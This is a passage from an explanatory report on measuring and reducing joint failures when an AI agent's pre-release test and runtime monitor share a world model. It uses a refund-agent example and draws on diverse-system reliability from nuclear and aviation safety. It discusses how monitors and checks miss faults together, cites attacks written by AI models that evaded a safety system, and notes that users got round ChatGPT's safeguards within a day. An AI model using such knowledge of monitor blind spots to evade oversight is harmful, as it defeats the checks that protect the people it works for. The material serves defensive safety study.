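Records from normal use have a different gap, because they contain only the faults that at least one check caught. In the example, a developer would see the 81 faults that both checks caught and the 5 that each caught alone, but not the 9 that both missed. Wildlife researchers estimate how many animals two searches both missed by multiplying the number found only in the first search by the number found only in the second, then dividing by the number found in both. Here that gives 5 × 5 / 81, or about 0.3 faults, when the true number is 9.

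*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) explains why the estimate is so low. It studies AI agents that pick out items for a human expert to judge, and proves that this calculation gives only a lower limit on the number of missed items if the agents tend to find the same ones. Agreement among the agents, however many there are, doesn't show that they are right. Without assumptions about how the agents fail, the only way to determine what they all missed is to judge items that none of them picked.

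### How many faults are enough

The 64 per cent rests on only 14 faults. A Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works reasonably well with small samples, shows how uncertain it is. For an observed proportion p in a sample of n, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 9/14 and n = 14, it runs from about 39 to 84 per cent. The monitor almost certainly does worse on these faults than its overall score of 14 per cent suggests, but the developer can't tell whether it misses two fifths of them or four fifths.

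To narrow the interval to about 10 points either side, the developer would need around 90 faults that testing missed. At a miss rate of 14 per cent, that would mean planting more than 600 faults. If monitor runs are expensive, the developer can test every copy, then run the monitor on all the faults that testing missed and a random sample of those it caught.

The formula also assumes that the faults are separate draws. If all nine joint misses are versions of the duplicate refund, the developer has found one blind spot nine times, and the uncertainty is much greater than the formula suggests. Ghanem recommends reporting results, with intervals, for each class of fault, because two checks can fail together on one class and independently on another.

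A developer may also find no joint misses. If the true joint miss rate is u, the chance of seeing none in 300 randomly drawn faults is (1 − u)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when u is 0.99 per cent, so the upper 95 per cent bound on the joint miss rate is about 1 per cent. The monitor's miss rate on faults that testing missed is more important, but its bound is weaker because it is based on fewer faults. If testing missed 42 of the 300 and the monitor caught all 42, the upper 95 per cent bound on that rate is 6.9 per cent.

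These bounds apply to real agents only if the planted faults are representative. In *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (2001) give each possible fault a probability that developers will introduce it and a probability that a situation in use will trigger it. A representative sample would draw faults in proportion to the first probability, and an estimate of failures in use would also weight them by the second. Popov and Strigini call these probabilities "unknown and unmeasurable in practice". Developers can approximate them from past bug reports, but 300 faults that someone found easy to write don't justify a bound of 1 per cent.

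### Limits that hold without independence

Some developers have only separate scores, for instance because they bought the monitor from a vendor. They can still put a limit on joint misses, because every joint miss is also a miss by each check. If the test misses a share a of faults and the monitor a share b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(a, b)

Suppose the test misses 14 per cent of faults and the monitor misses 5 per cent. Up to 5 per cent of faults could get past both, about seven times the 0.7 per cent found by multiplying the two rates. In that case, the monitor would miss 36 per cent of the faults that testing missed. These limits hold only if both rates were measured on the same mix of faults. If a vendor reports that its monitor misses 5 per cent of malicious messages, that doesn't limit the share of refund errors it could miss.

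*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, published in August 2026, extends this kind of limit to larger groups. It includes a two-by-two table of results from 6,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another that used the same language model. Both agents failed on 36.3 per cent of tasks, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent. When the first agent failed, the second failed 92 per cent of the time, or 87 per cent if it used a different vendor's model. The handover explains some of this, since the first agent's mistake can cause the second's, but failures were also correlated when the agents worked separately.

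The paper's main contribution is a reliability certificate, a guaranteed minimum for how often every agent in a group succeeds. The calculation starts from measured success rates for single agents and pairs, with an allowance for sampling error. It then considers every way the successes could overlap that fits those rates and takes the worst case.

The same reasoning works for misses. Suppose a test, a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 14 faults in 100, and each pair misses 9. Of the test's 14 misses, the monitor shares 9 and the reviewer shares 9. Those two groups of 9 must overlap in at least 4 faults and can overlap in at most 9, so all three checks miss between 4 and 9 per cent of the faults. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives 0.27 per cent. With only two checks and a full table, a developer can count the joint misses directly. The certificate is more useful for several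 checks that nobody has run on the same set of faults.

The guarantee can be far below the real performance. In one trial, four agents all succeeded on 53.3 per cent of 717 tasks. The certificate guaranteed 24.6 per cent from the rates for single agents and pairs, and 41.2 per cent once it included groups of three. A standard statistical model of correlation may give a higher figure, but the paper shows that using one can be unsafe. In simulations where the fitted model matched every single and pair rate but had the wrong overall pattern, its supposed 95 per cent bound was correct 36 per cent of the time with 250 tasks and 1 per cent with 2,000, because more data made the bound more precise around the wrong value.

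The certificate is valid however failures overlap, provided that tasks are independent draws from a fixed mix. It covers only the tested model versions and arrangement of agents, so a developer who updates a shared world model needs new measurements. A second version lets developers check the results after every task and stop whenever they like, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. The trials covered retail and financial tasks but didn't include a simulator-based test or a forecast monitor.

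### Crossing the test model with the monitor model

Planting faults in one pipeline doesn't show whether sharing a world model causes its joint misses. To find out, researchers would build two similarly accurate world models, A and B, run every planted fault through all four combinations of test model and monitor model, and count joint misses against the real environment. If the models' blind spots were the same size and half of each overlapped, as in one of the earlier calculations, the joint miss rates would be:

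| | Monitor uses A | Monitor uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Test uses A | 9.25% | 5.20% |
| Test uses B | 5.20% | 9.25% |

The effect of sharing is the average joint miss rate with one model minus the average with two:

D = (J_AA + J_BB)/2 − (J_AB + J_BA)/2

Here D is 4.05 percentage points. If a(i, A) and b(i, A) are again the probabilities that the test and the monitor miss fault i when they use model A, the same independence assumption as before gives

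D = ½ E[(a(i, A) − a(i, B)) × (b(i, A) − b(i, B))]

D is positive when the model that makes the test miss a fault tends to make the monitor miss it too.

A difference in accuracy between the models could also distort the result, and the formula gives the size of the effect. If using B instead of A raised each check's miss rate by 20 points on every fault, D would be 2 points even though neither model had a blind spot of its own. Faults that are equally hard to detect with either model contribute nothing to D, so researchers should report all four rates as well as the difference.

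Matching the models on average accuracy isn't enough, because two models that predict successes equally well can differ widely in how they predict failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) compared seven robot world models with reference runs, mostly in conventional simulators. In one simulator, the model that best tracked differences in policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference on that measure, but only 0.05 on the stage at which policies failed. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, so chance explains little of the gap. When the researchers changed a scene, for example by turning a bottle, the models underestimated the effect on success in 400 of 420 comparisons. Researchers running the crossed experiment should therefore match A and B on known failures, using a separate set of faults, and repeat some runs to measure the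 noise.

The concern would be strongly supported if D were clearly above zero for several pairs of models and most of the extra joint misses involved faults that the shared model misrepresented. It would be weakened if D stayed below a margin fixed in advance, say half a percentage point, and the test included enough faults to rule out a larger effect. If D were near zero but all four rates were high, the checks would still fail together, but a second model of that kind wouldn't help.

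No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run this experiment. Zhan and colleagues came closest to running half of it, by measuring how often an agent's action fails in a real home after a simulator has passed it. Their simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but the camera recorded 42 failures, each lasting less than a second, such as a lamp still lit a tenth of a second after the off command. A second simulator gave the same verdict as the first on every case they shared, so using separate software revealed nothing new. Both simulators were conventional programs, and the study did not vary the runtime monitor.

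*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the test and the monitor share a model. Agents ran simulated missions such as medical evacuation, and the monitor tried each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it. The monitor reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero. But an error in the simulated world could affect both the test and the monitor's predictions without changing that result. The study did not include a monitor with a separate model.

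Several designs do only part of what the experiment needs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) repeats driving tests in three simulators and treats a failure as real if it appears in all of them, so it does not find hazards that all three miss. He and Yu compare joint failures among AI reviewers with shared and separate evidence, but only in a synthetic simulation. Ghanem proposes varying whether the AI that writes software and the AI that checks it come from the same source. The proposal includes which results would refute the hypothesis of shared failures, but Ghanem has not run the test.

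### Faults that nobody thinks to plant

The main objection to these measurements is that people plant only the faults they can imagine. Someone who believes the 24-hour rule will see no reason to plant a duplicate refund through the instant-settlement provider, so the measurement will leave out the kind of fault that both checks miss.

This bias can be large. In the earlier example of a fully shared blind spot, the two checks jointly miss 9.25 per cent of faults. If the developer planted only faults that the world model represents properly, each check would miss 5 per cent and they would jointly miss 0.25 per cent, about a fortieth of the true rate. Planting thousands more faults of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but leave the bias unchanged.

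Planted faults can also be too easy to spot. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) edited records of real agent runs to contain known faults, and set five conditions for using them as evidence. One was that a simple rule could not find the faults from traces left by the editing. Their first set failed this condition because each edit left an inconsistency that such a rule detected every time. A second set removed that inconsistency, but people had not yet confirmed that the faults were real. The researchers did not treat results from either set as evidence.

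Real incidents include events that nobody foresaw, but they can't directly give a joint miss rate. A company's own incident list consists largely of faults that got past both checks, so replaying it would make the monitor look worse than it is. Incidents from before the company installed the monitor, or from other companies, are fairer because this pair of checks didn't select them, but they still leave out harm that nobody noticed. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated security systems that Ghanem describes, illustrates the difficulty of counting what goes unnoticed. The finalists found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, a miss rate of 14 per cent. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, but the miss rate for real ones can't be calculated because nobody knows how many the systems missed.

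A field trial can supply part of the missing information. The developer releases the agent with low limits, such as a maximum refund of £5, and has someone check bank records for a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. In an example from Chang and Zhang, 800 of 1,000 items are unexamined, and judging a random 192 of them is enough to estimate the share of the whole collection that the screeners missed to within 5 percentage points. Rare harm needs a larger sample. If 300 randomly chosen actions are all harmless, as many as 1 per cent of allowed actions could still be harmful. Popov and Strigini make the same point about safety systems with two separately built programs, which usually fail too rarely in service for anyone to measure how much the second program helped.

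Developers can also ask outsiders to write the faults, which can change the result. The safety system in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) caught every fault that the researchers injected, but only 76 per cent of attacks written by other AI models, or 80 per cent with an extra behaviour monitor. The paper attributes the gap to attacks that didn't contain a fault of the intended kind, and reports that the system caught all those that did. This explanation may be right, but it uses the researchers' own definition of a fault to decide which attacks count. A study of joint misses should instead count the attacks that cause harm in the real environment.

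Outsiders help most if they know something the builders of the world model don't. An employee of the instant-settlement provider would know that refunds are final, and could plant the fault that the shop's own staff would leave out.

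## What to share and what to separate

Separate world models can create gaps of their own. Suppose the online shop's testers let the refund agent propose large refunds because they expect the monitor to stop any above £100. Their simulator adds up all the payments on an order, so it counts a £150 refund as large even if the agent splits it. The monitor uses a model that treats each payment separately. If the agent pays the £150 in two halves, the testers assume the monitor will stop it, but the monitor allows both payments because each is under £100. If both checks used one model, they would measure the refund the same way.

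### The case for sharing

This consistency is hard to maintain across a whole safety process. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) points out that simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) may each encode different interpretations of uncertainty, operating limits and acceptable risk. The problem grows as systems become more adaptive. For example, an autonomous car may have passed its tests under certain assumptions about visibility, but it can detect that fog has violated those assumptions only if its onboard software includes them.

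A shared model also makes better use of scarce data, and one good model can work better than two poor ones. In the earlier calculation, two checks sharing a model with a small blind spot missed slightly fewer faults than two checks with separate, poorer models whose blind spots half overlapped. Corrections are simpler too, because when the accounts team learns that one provider's refunds are final, someone has to update only one model, and there is no second model to leave out of date.

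Boeing reportedly decided against diverse application software in its 777 airliner for a related reason. According to *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013), the argument was that diversity requires strict isolation between teams, which would harm the system by stopping engineers from communicating. Salako and Strigini reply that developers don't face an all-or-nothing choice. If a manager corrects an error in the specification and tells every team, the correction removes a likely shared fault, but its wording may also lead every team to approach the problem in the same way. Communication can thus make each version less likely to fail, but also make the other versions more likely to fail when one does. The best arrangement may lie somewhere between complete isolation and a single version.

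### Pooling the test cases

A developer can keep two world models separate and still check both against the same real cases. Sharing cases tends to make the models' remaining errors more alike, as the formula for a common test suite shows, but Popov and Littlewood explain why pooling the cases can still be the better choice.

Suppose the shop has two sets of real refunds, and each set has an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing any given modelling error. If both models contain the same error, it survives in both only when both sets miss it. That happens 25 per cent of the time, whether each model gets one set or both models get both sets. If the models have different errors that affect the same refund, both errors survive 25 per cent of the time when each model gets one set. If both models get both sets, both errors survive only when both sets miss both errors, which happens about 6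 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Pooling does no worse in either case, because each model still gets every refund it would have had without pooling.

This arithmetic assumes that running extra cases takes almost no effort. When cases are easy to create but hard to run, Popov and Littlewood favour giving each version its own set. They consider that situation more realistic for software, and add that in practice both steps usually take a lot of effort, which their model does not address. The shop is closer to what the arithmetic assumes, because finding out what happened to a payment may take a call to the provider, whereas running the payment through a model takes a moment.

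The answers recorded for the pooled cases must also be right. Popov and Littlewood observe that a wrong instruction sent to every team has the opposite effect to a shared test, because it puts the same error into every version. If the shop's records wrongly mark refunds through the instant-settlement provider as recovered, developers will change both models to match the records, and both will then contain the 24-hour rule.

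### Guaranteed safe AI

The guaranteed safe AI proposal gives a central world model an even larger role. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to. They argue that tests alone can't provide this assurance because testers may overlook serious failures. For example, OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day.

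The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the shop's model contains the 24-hour rule, a verifier could correctly prove that the agent never causes an unrecoverable loss, and the shop would still lose money. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe over n steps in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

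(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1 per cent, this is 90 per cent over 100 steps but 37 per cent over 1,000. The calculation is easy once ε is known, but people who believe in the 24-hour rule would set ε too low.

The proposal therefore includes other defences. Where feasible, the world model should overestimate the range of things that could happen. For refunds, it could include both success and failure as possible outcomes of a reversal unless someone has confirmed the provider's terms, and the verifier would have to show that the agent is safe either way. Two checks sharing this model would both allow for a failed reversal with the instant-settlement provider, but they would also block some harmless payments. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that looks for signs that the model is inaccurate, much as a surprise monitor does, and a trustworthy backup that takes over if it finds any. In their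 driving example, the backup has a shorter safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions about the road. So even this model-centred scheme has a fallback that depends less on the main model.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that an explicit model at least allows people to examine them. They rate a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale of world models and a model fully audited by experts much higher. The top of the scale is a specification that holds in every possible world and so needs no world model. Being able to examine a model is a good reason to prefer a readable one, but an auditor will catch the 24-hour rule only by checking it against something other than the handbook it came from.

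The monitor from Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) and the single symbolic model from Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a similar structure on a smaller scale. A single error in the symbolic model could invalidate a formal proof as well as the test and the monitor.

### Seven things to separate

Developers can separate more than the world model itself. Each separation removes one kind of shared error and leaves another.

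| What the two checks keep separate | Shared error this removes | Shared error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A gap in one set of records | A false belief repeated in both sets |
| Representation | A missing field, such as the payment provider | A wrong value in a field that both models have |
| Sensors and data feeds | A blocked camera or corrupted database | A misreading of correct signals |
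| Safety rules | A wrong limit or a missing regulation | A wrong prediction of what an action will do |
| Judge | One judge's habit of excusing a certain outcome | An ambiguous instruction that both judges misread |
| Threshold calibration | An alarm level tuned to simulated losses | A harm that neither risk score reflects |
| Team | One engineer's misunderstanding | A handbook or clarification that both teams use |

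Some of these separations work only in combination. A second model can't use the provider's contract if it has no field for the provider, and adding that field doesn't help if every training record lists the refund as recovered. Changing the judge may also help less than a developer hopes, because language models from different companies can make similar errors.

Software that processes sensor data can undermine an otherwise diverse design. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia. The cause was a poor algorithm for filtering out spikes in the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, and that software had no diverse backup. When two checks depend on one obscured camera, Stanford Law School suggests adding sensors, making the robot behave cautiously while its view is blocked,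 or physically restricting the workspace. The last two options make the robot safer without adding a second view.

Some of the clearest evidence supports keeping safety rules separate. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes an experiment in which three versions of a reactor protection program contained 104 faults, 12 of them caused by the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the other faults but hardly any of these, leaving 18 faults, 10 of them from the specification. In another reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland produced programs whose only faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Using separate teams still helped because they interpreted the gaps differently. Five of the faults each appeared in only one version, and two appeared in two versions.

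Writing two specifications is not an easy remedy. Bishop warns that the two may not be equivalent, and that diverse software has limited benefits when everyone conforms closely to the wrong specification. Bishop suggests applying diversity at a higher level, with a second safeguard that works differently.

#### Joint failures from the alarm logic

Two checks can also fail together because of how they combine warnings. Suppose each check blocks a refund if any of several warnings applies, such as a large amount, a new customer or an unrecoverable duplicate. An error in the last warning then matters only if no other warning applies. Assume that another warning applies to 90 per cent of harmful duplicates, and that each check independently gets recoverability wrong 20 per cent of the time. Each check then allows 2 per cent of harmful duplicates. If the checks failed independently, both would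 allow the same harmful duplicate in 0.04 per cent of cases. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4 per cent, because both checks fail only on the 10 per cent of harmful duplicates with no other warning.

Bishop calls this error masking. It makes joint failures more frequent than if failures were independent, by a factor of 1/P₀, where P₀ is the probability that no other warning applies. Here the factor is 10. The launch-interceptor program in Knight and Leveson's experiment has many conditions of this type, and Bishop suggests that the program may be close to a worst case for error masking.

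The extra warnings have still made the shop safer, because without them 4 per cent of harmful duplicates would get past both checks. A strong correlation between two checks is therefore not enough to justify a second world model. The developer also needs to know how many faults get through and why.

### A second predictor and a refund cap

A second predictor from another company would not stop the duplicate refund if the shop trained it on the same records. Those records mark refunds through the instant-settlement provider as reversible, so both predictors would predict that the duplicate is harmless, and the monitor would allow the payment.

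Instead, the shop could have its payment system add up the agent's refunds each day and refuse any that would take the total above £500. This cap doesn't depend on a forecast or on a judgment about which refunds are reversible. If the agent begins duplicating refunds through the instant-settlement provider, the shop can lose at most £500 a day, even if the test, the monitor and both predictors are wrong.

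The cap does not prevent the first loss. A single £40 duplicate refund each day would stay under it and cost the shop £14,600 a year, so somebody also needs to compare refunds with bank statements. The cap will sometimes block legitimate payments, for instance when a faulty product leads to £2,000 of genuine claims in one day. It must also cover every way the agent can pay, because losses could exceed £500 if, for example, gift cards didn't count towards the total.

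### Simple monitors and fallback controllers

The refund cap is a simple monitor. It checks a property that engineers can state and measure without a detailed model. Littlewood and Rushby analyse systems in which a complex component does the work and a much simpler monitor raises an alarm if that component becomes unsafe. Once the alarm sounds, other systems ignore the complex component's output. This turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so something else has to take over.

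At the shop, this fallback controller can be a queue where staff approve refunds by hand. A robot might slow down, stop, ask for help or switch to simpler control software. The safest response depends on the situation. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that nobody should simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

A simple monitor is useful only if the system acts on its alarm. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in February 2005, on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. Two computers managed the fuel, with the one judged healthier in charge. It issued the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.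 The flawed method of judging the computers' health therefore disabled both the fuel control and the independent warning.

The shop would repeat this mistake if it exempted "recoverable" refunds from the cap and used the world model to determine which refunds qualify. The 24-hour rule would then exempt every duplicate, and the cap would no longer be a separate safeguard.

Monitors can also do harm by acting when they should not. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as physically implausible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification was wrong, because the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

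### A monitor that may be perfect

Simplicity also makes it easier to calculate how reliable two safeguards are together. Littlewood and Rushby's work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim convincingly that it has no faults. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler, so it could plausibly have no design faults.

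Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor should shut down. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

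Multiplying two failure rates is normally a mistake, because demands that are hard for A may also be hard for B. Here, though, p_B is the probability that B has a dangerous design fault, and whether B has one does not change from one demand to the next. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. The proof then assumes, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the true probability that both fail is no higher than the product.

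The result holds only under several conditions. Each channel must be able to make the system safe without the other. "Perfect" must mean that B never fails dangerously in the real world, which is stronger than meeting its written specification. Assessors must estimate p_A from tests that represent real use, with an oracle that recognises failures correctly. Their uncertainty about p_A must also be independent of their uncertainty about p_B. If evidence that raises the estimate of p_A should also raise the estimate of p_B, multiplying the two averages gives too low an answer.

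Littlewood and Rushby also report a result that holds even if the assessor's doubts about the two channels are not independent. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident of the same for p_B, can be 85 per cent confident that both channels fail together on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The assessor gets these figures by multiplying the two bounds and adding the 5 and 10 per cent doubts. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, later extended the approach to a channel that is "quasi-perfect".

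We can adapt the bound to a pre-release test followed by a simple monitor by counting faults instead of demands. If the test misses 14 per cent of faults and there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor is imperfect, we expect at most 0.14 per cent of faults to get past both, compared with 9.25 per cent in the earlier example with a fully shared world model. This comparison overstates the simple monitor's advantage, because the monitor may be perfect at a much narrower job. The refund cap might never let the agent pay out more than £500 a day, but it does not stop a £40 duplicate refund. A learned forecast monitor covers more kinds of harm, but nobody could credibly claim that it is perfect.

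### A false requirement in both channels

The bound fails if both channels rely on the same false requirement. Suppose the shop replaces its forecast monitor with a few lines of code that block any duplicate refund unless a table lists the provider as reversible. Engineers prove the code does exactly this, but they copied the table from the payments handbook, which contains the 24-hour rule.

The proof is valid, but the monitor will certainly let through duplicates paid by the instant-settlement provider, so its probability of imperfection is 1, not 1 in 100. The test also undercounts the agent's harmful actions, because its simulator follows the same handbook. Both inputs to the formula are wrong for the same reason, so their small product is meaningless.

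Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with an extra term, C, which is the probability that the two channels share a fault:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

Here p_A and p_B are the assessors' estimates if there is no shared fault. With C at 1 in 100,000 and the earlier values for the two channels, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If the shared requirement has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the bound rises to just over 1 per cent, and improving either channel hardly changes it. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that a shared fault makes the system fail on every demand, whereas the 24-hour rule affects only one provider.

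The shop can reduce C by checking the table against each provider's contract, or by blocking every duplicate refund whether or not the money is recoverable. The second option inconveniences some customers, but the monitor no longer depends on the requirement that might be false.

### Comparing two models

A second world model gives developers a second check and also lets them compare the two models' predictions and investigate where they differ. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, published November 2026) tested this on factory simulations. In the study, AI agents built simulations of production lines and other systems from written descriptions. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model, 30 produced a model that ran normally but gave wrong answers, and 6 ended at a usage limit.

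The researchers also seeded 45 defects into correct models and tried three ways of finding them. Checking that a model builds and runs caught 4. Behavioural checks, for example that parts don't vanish and that no worker is busy at a stopped machine, caught 11. Comparing the model's results with a reference model's caught 32. The comparison accepted differences of up to 5 per cent in output and 15 per cent in waiting times, so a defect with a smaller effect could pass. That tolerance would be a serious weakness in a safety test, where a rare hazard may barely change the averages. Developers who compare world models for safety should look at individual predictions, especially those about irreversible actions.

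Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then had an agent rebuild a published model of a workshop that welds parts for offshore wind turbine foundations. The original, built by experts, predicted 4.84 working days per foundation. The agent wrote three new models separately, as ordinary code, and they predicted between 5.11 and 5.14 days. Because of this gap, the researchers examined the original stage by stage and found that it reserved the wrong crane during one assembly step. The corrected original predicted 4.98 days, and nine models rebuilt from a corrected description came within 0.4 per cent of that.

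The three new models were also wrong, although they agreed closely with each other. The researchers had written the agent's instructions from the original model, so the instructions contained the same crane error. The new models were still useful because they differed from the original enough to make someone investigate. A disagreement between models shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

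In another task, the instructions said that demand had doubled, although the starting model already included the increase. All nine attempts by two Claude models doubled demand again. Comparing the nine results with each other would not have revealed the mistake. The evidence also comes from one industrial case and models from one AI company. The first author had helped build the original workshop model and wrote the instructions.

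Even so, each of the three new models took only about 14 minutes and 2 dollars to produce, compared with the paper's estimate of about two weeks for an engineer to build a comparable one. When an agent can write a simulation from a description, time and money are no longer much of a reason to avoid building a second model. The hard part is finding a description, or a set of records, with different errors.

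#### Investigating every disagreement

Software engineers have long compared programs in this way, which they call back-to-back testing. Bishop reports that it found 31 of 33 faults in one experiment, but only 18 of 27 and 123 of 270 in two others. How the researchers treated disagreements may partly explain the difference. In the first experiment, they examined all three programs whenever any of them disagreed. In the other two, a fault counted as found only if a majority vote identified it, so two programs with the same fault could outvote a correct one. If the shop compares three world models and only one predicts that a refund is final, it should call the provider before it trusts the majority.

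Popov and Littlewood describe a limit to repeated comparison. In the worst case, whenever two programs fail on the same input, they give the same wrong answer. Comparison then never exposes their joint failures, and every repair removes a fault that the other program would have covered. The programs become more alike, and the pair is no more reliable than before. The same would happen to two world models if developers corrected them only against each other, so some corrections have to come from real outcomes.

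Keeping diverse versions consistent may also reduce their diversity. A railway signalling system, for example, may have two safe options, to stop one train or the other, and separate programs must choose the same one. The extra points of agreement constrain the programs' designs. A test and a monitor largely avoid this problem because each can stop the agent on its own. Bishop describes the same arrangement in Canadian CANDU reactors, where two computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms and don't need to vote.

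### Nuclear, industrial and aviation guidance

Safety guidance in other industries limits how much credit a developer can take for having two safeguards. Littlewood and Rushby report that in the UK nuclear industry in 2012, the recommended limit for common-cause faults was 1 in 100,000. A developer with two channels that each failed on one demand in 1,000 therefore could not claim that both would fail on only one in a million, however different the channels were.

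The IEC 61508 checklist instead estimates the share of failures that have a common cause. With its values for decision-making units, the beta-factor formula gives 6 to 51 joint failures per million demands for the same two channels, compared with a minimum of 10 under the nuclear limit. A good checklist score can therefore support a claim of fewer joint failures than the nuclear limit allows.

Aviation guidance puts more emphasis on the monitor. As of 2012, its rules did not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. One recommended design for the most critical systems combined a main component developed to a middling level of rigour (level C) with a monitor developed to the highest (level A). AI developers can't apply such rigour to a large learned model, but they can apply it to a simple monitor such as a refund cap.

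The principle of a claim limit also applies to world models, although none of these numbers carries over directly. A limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense for requirements that engineers have analysed for years, but it would be far too optimistic for a learned model that is wrong about 2 refunds in 100. A developer whose test and monitor share a world model should not claim a joint miss rate lower than the chance that the model is wrong about something both checks depend on.

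### A minimum set of separations

The following minimum is a judgement, since no experiment has compared these arrangements on AI agents. If an agent can cause irreversible harm, four things should not depend on the world model that its test and monitor share:

1. A limit on the total harm the agent can do, enforced by a system that neither the agent nor the world model can overrule.
2. The facts that determine whether an action is reversible, confirmed at their source by a person or a real trial.
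3. A record of what actually happened, such as bank statements or a separate sensor, which someone regularly compares with the model's predictions.
4. Some of the cases used to set alarm thresholds and to check the judge, taken from real outcomes.

The checks can share almost everything else at first, including the simulator, the definitions of harm and the validation cases. For an agent whose actions are low-stakes and easy to undo, a shared model with a surprise monitor may be enough. A second world model is worth adding if it draws on different facts and tests on seeded faults show that it reduces the number of faults both checks miss. Before buying one, the shop could send a £1 refund through each of its payment providers and try to get the money back.
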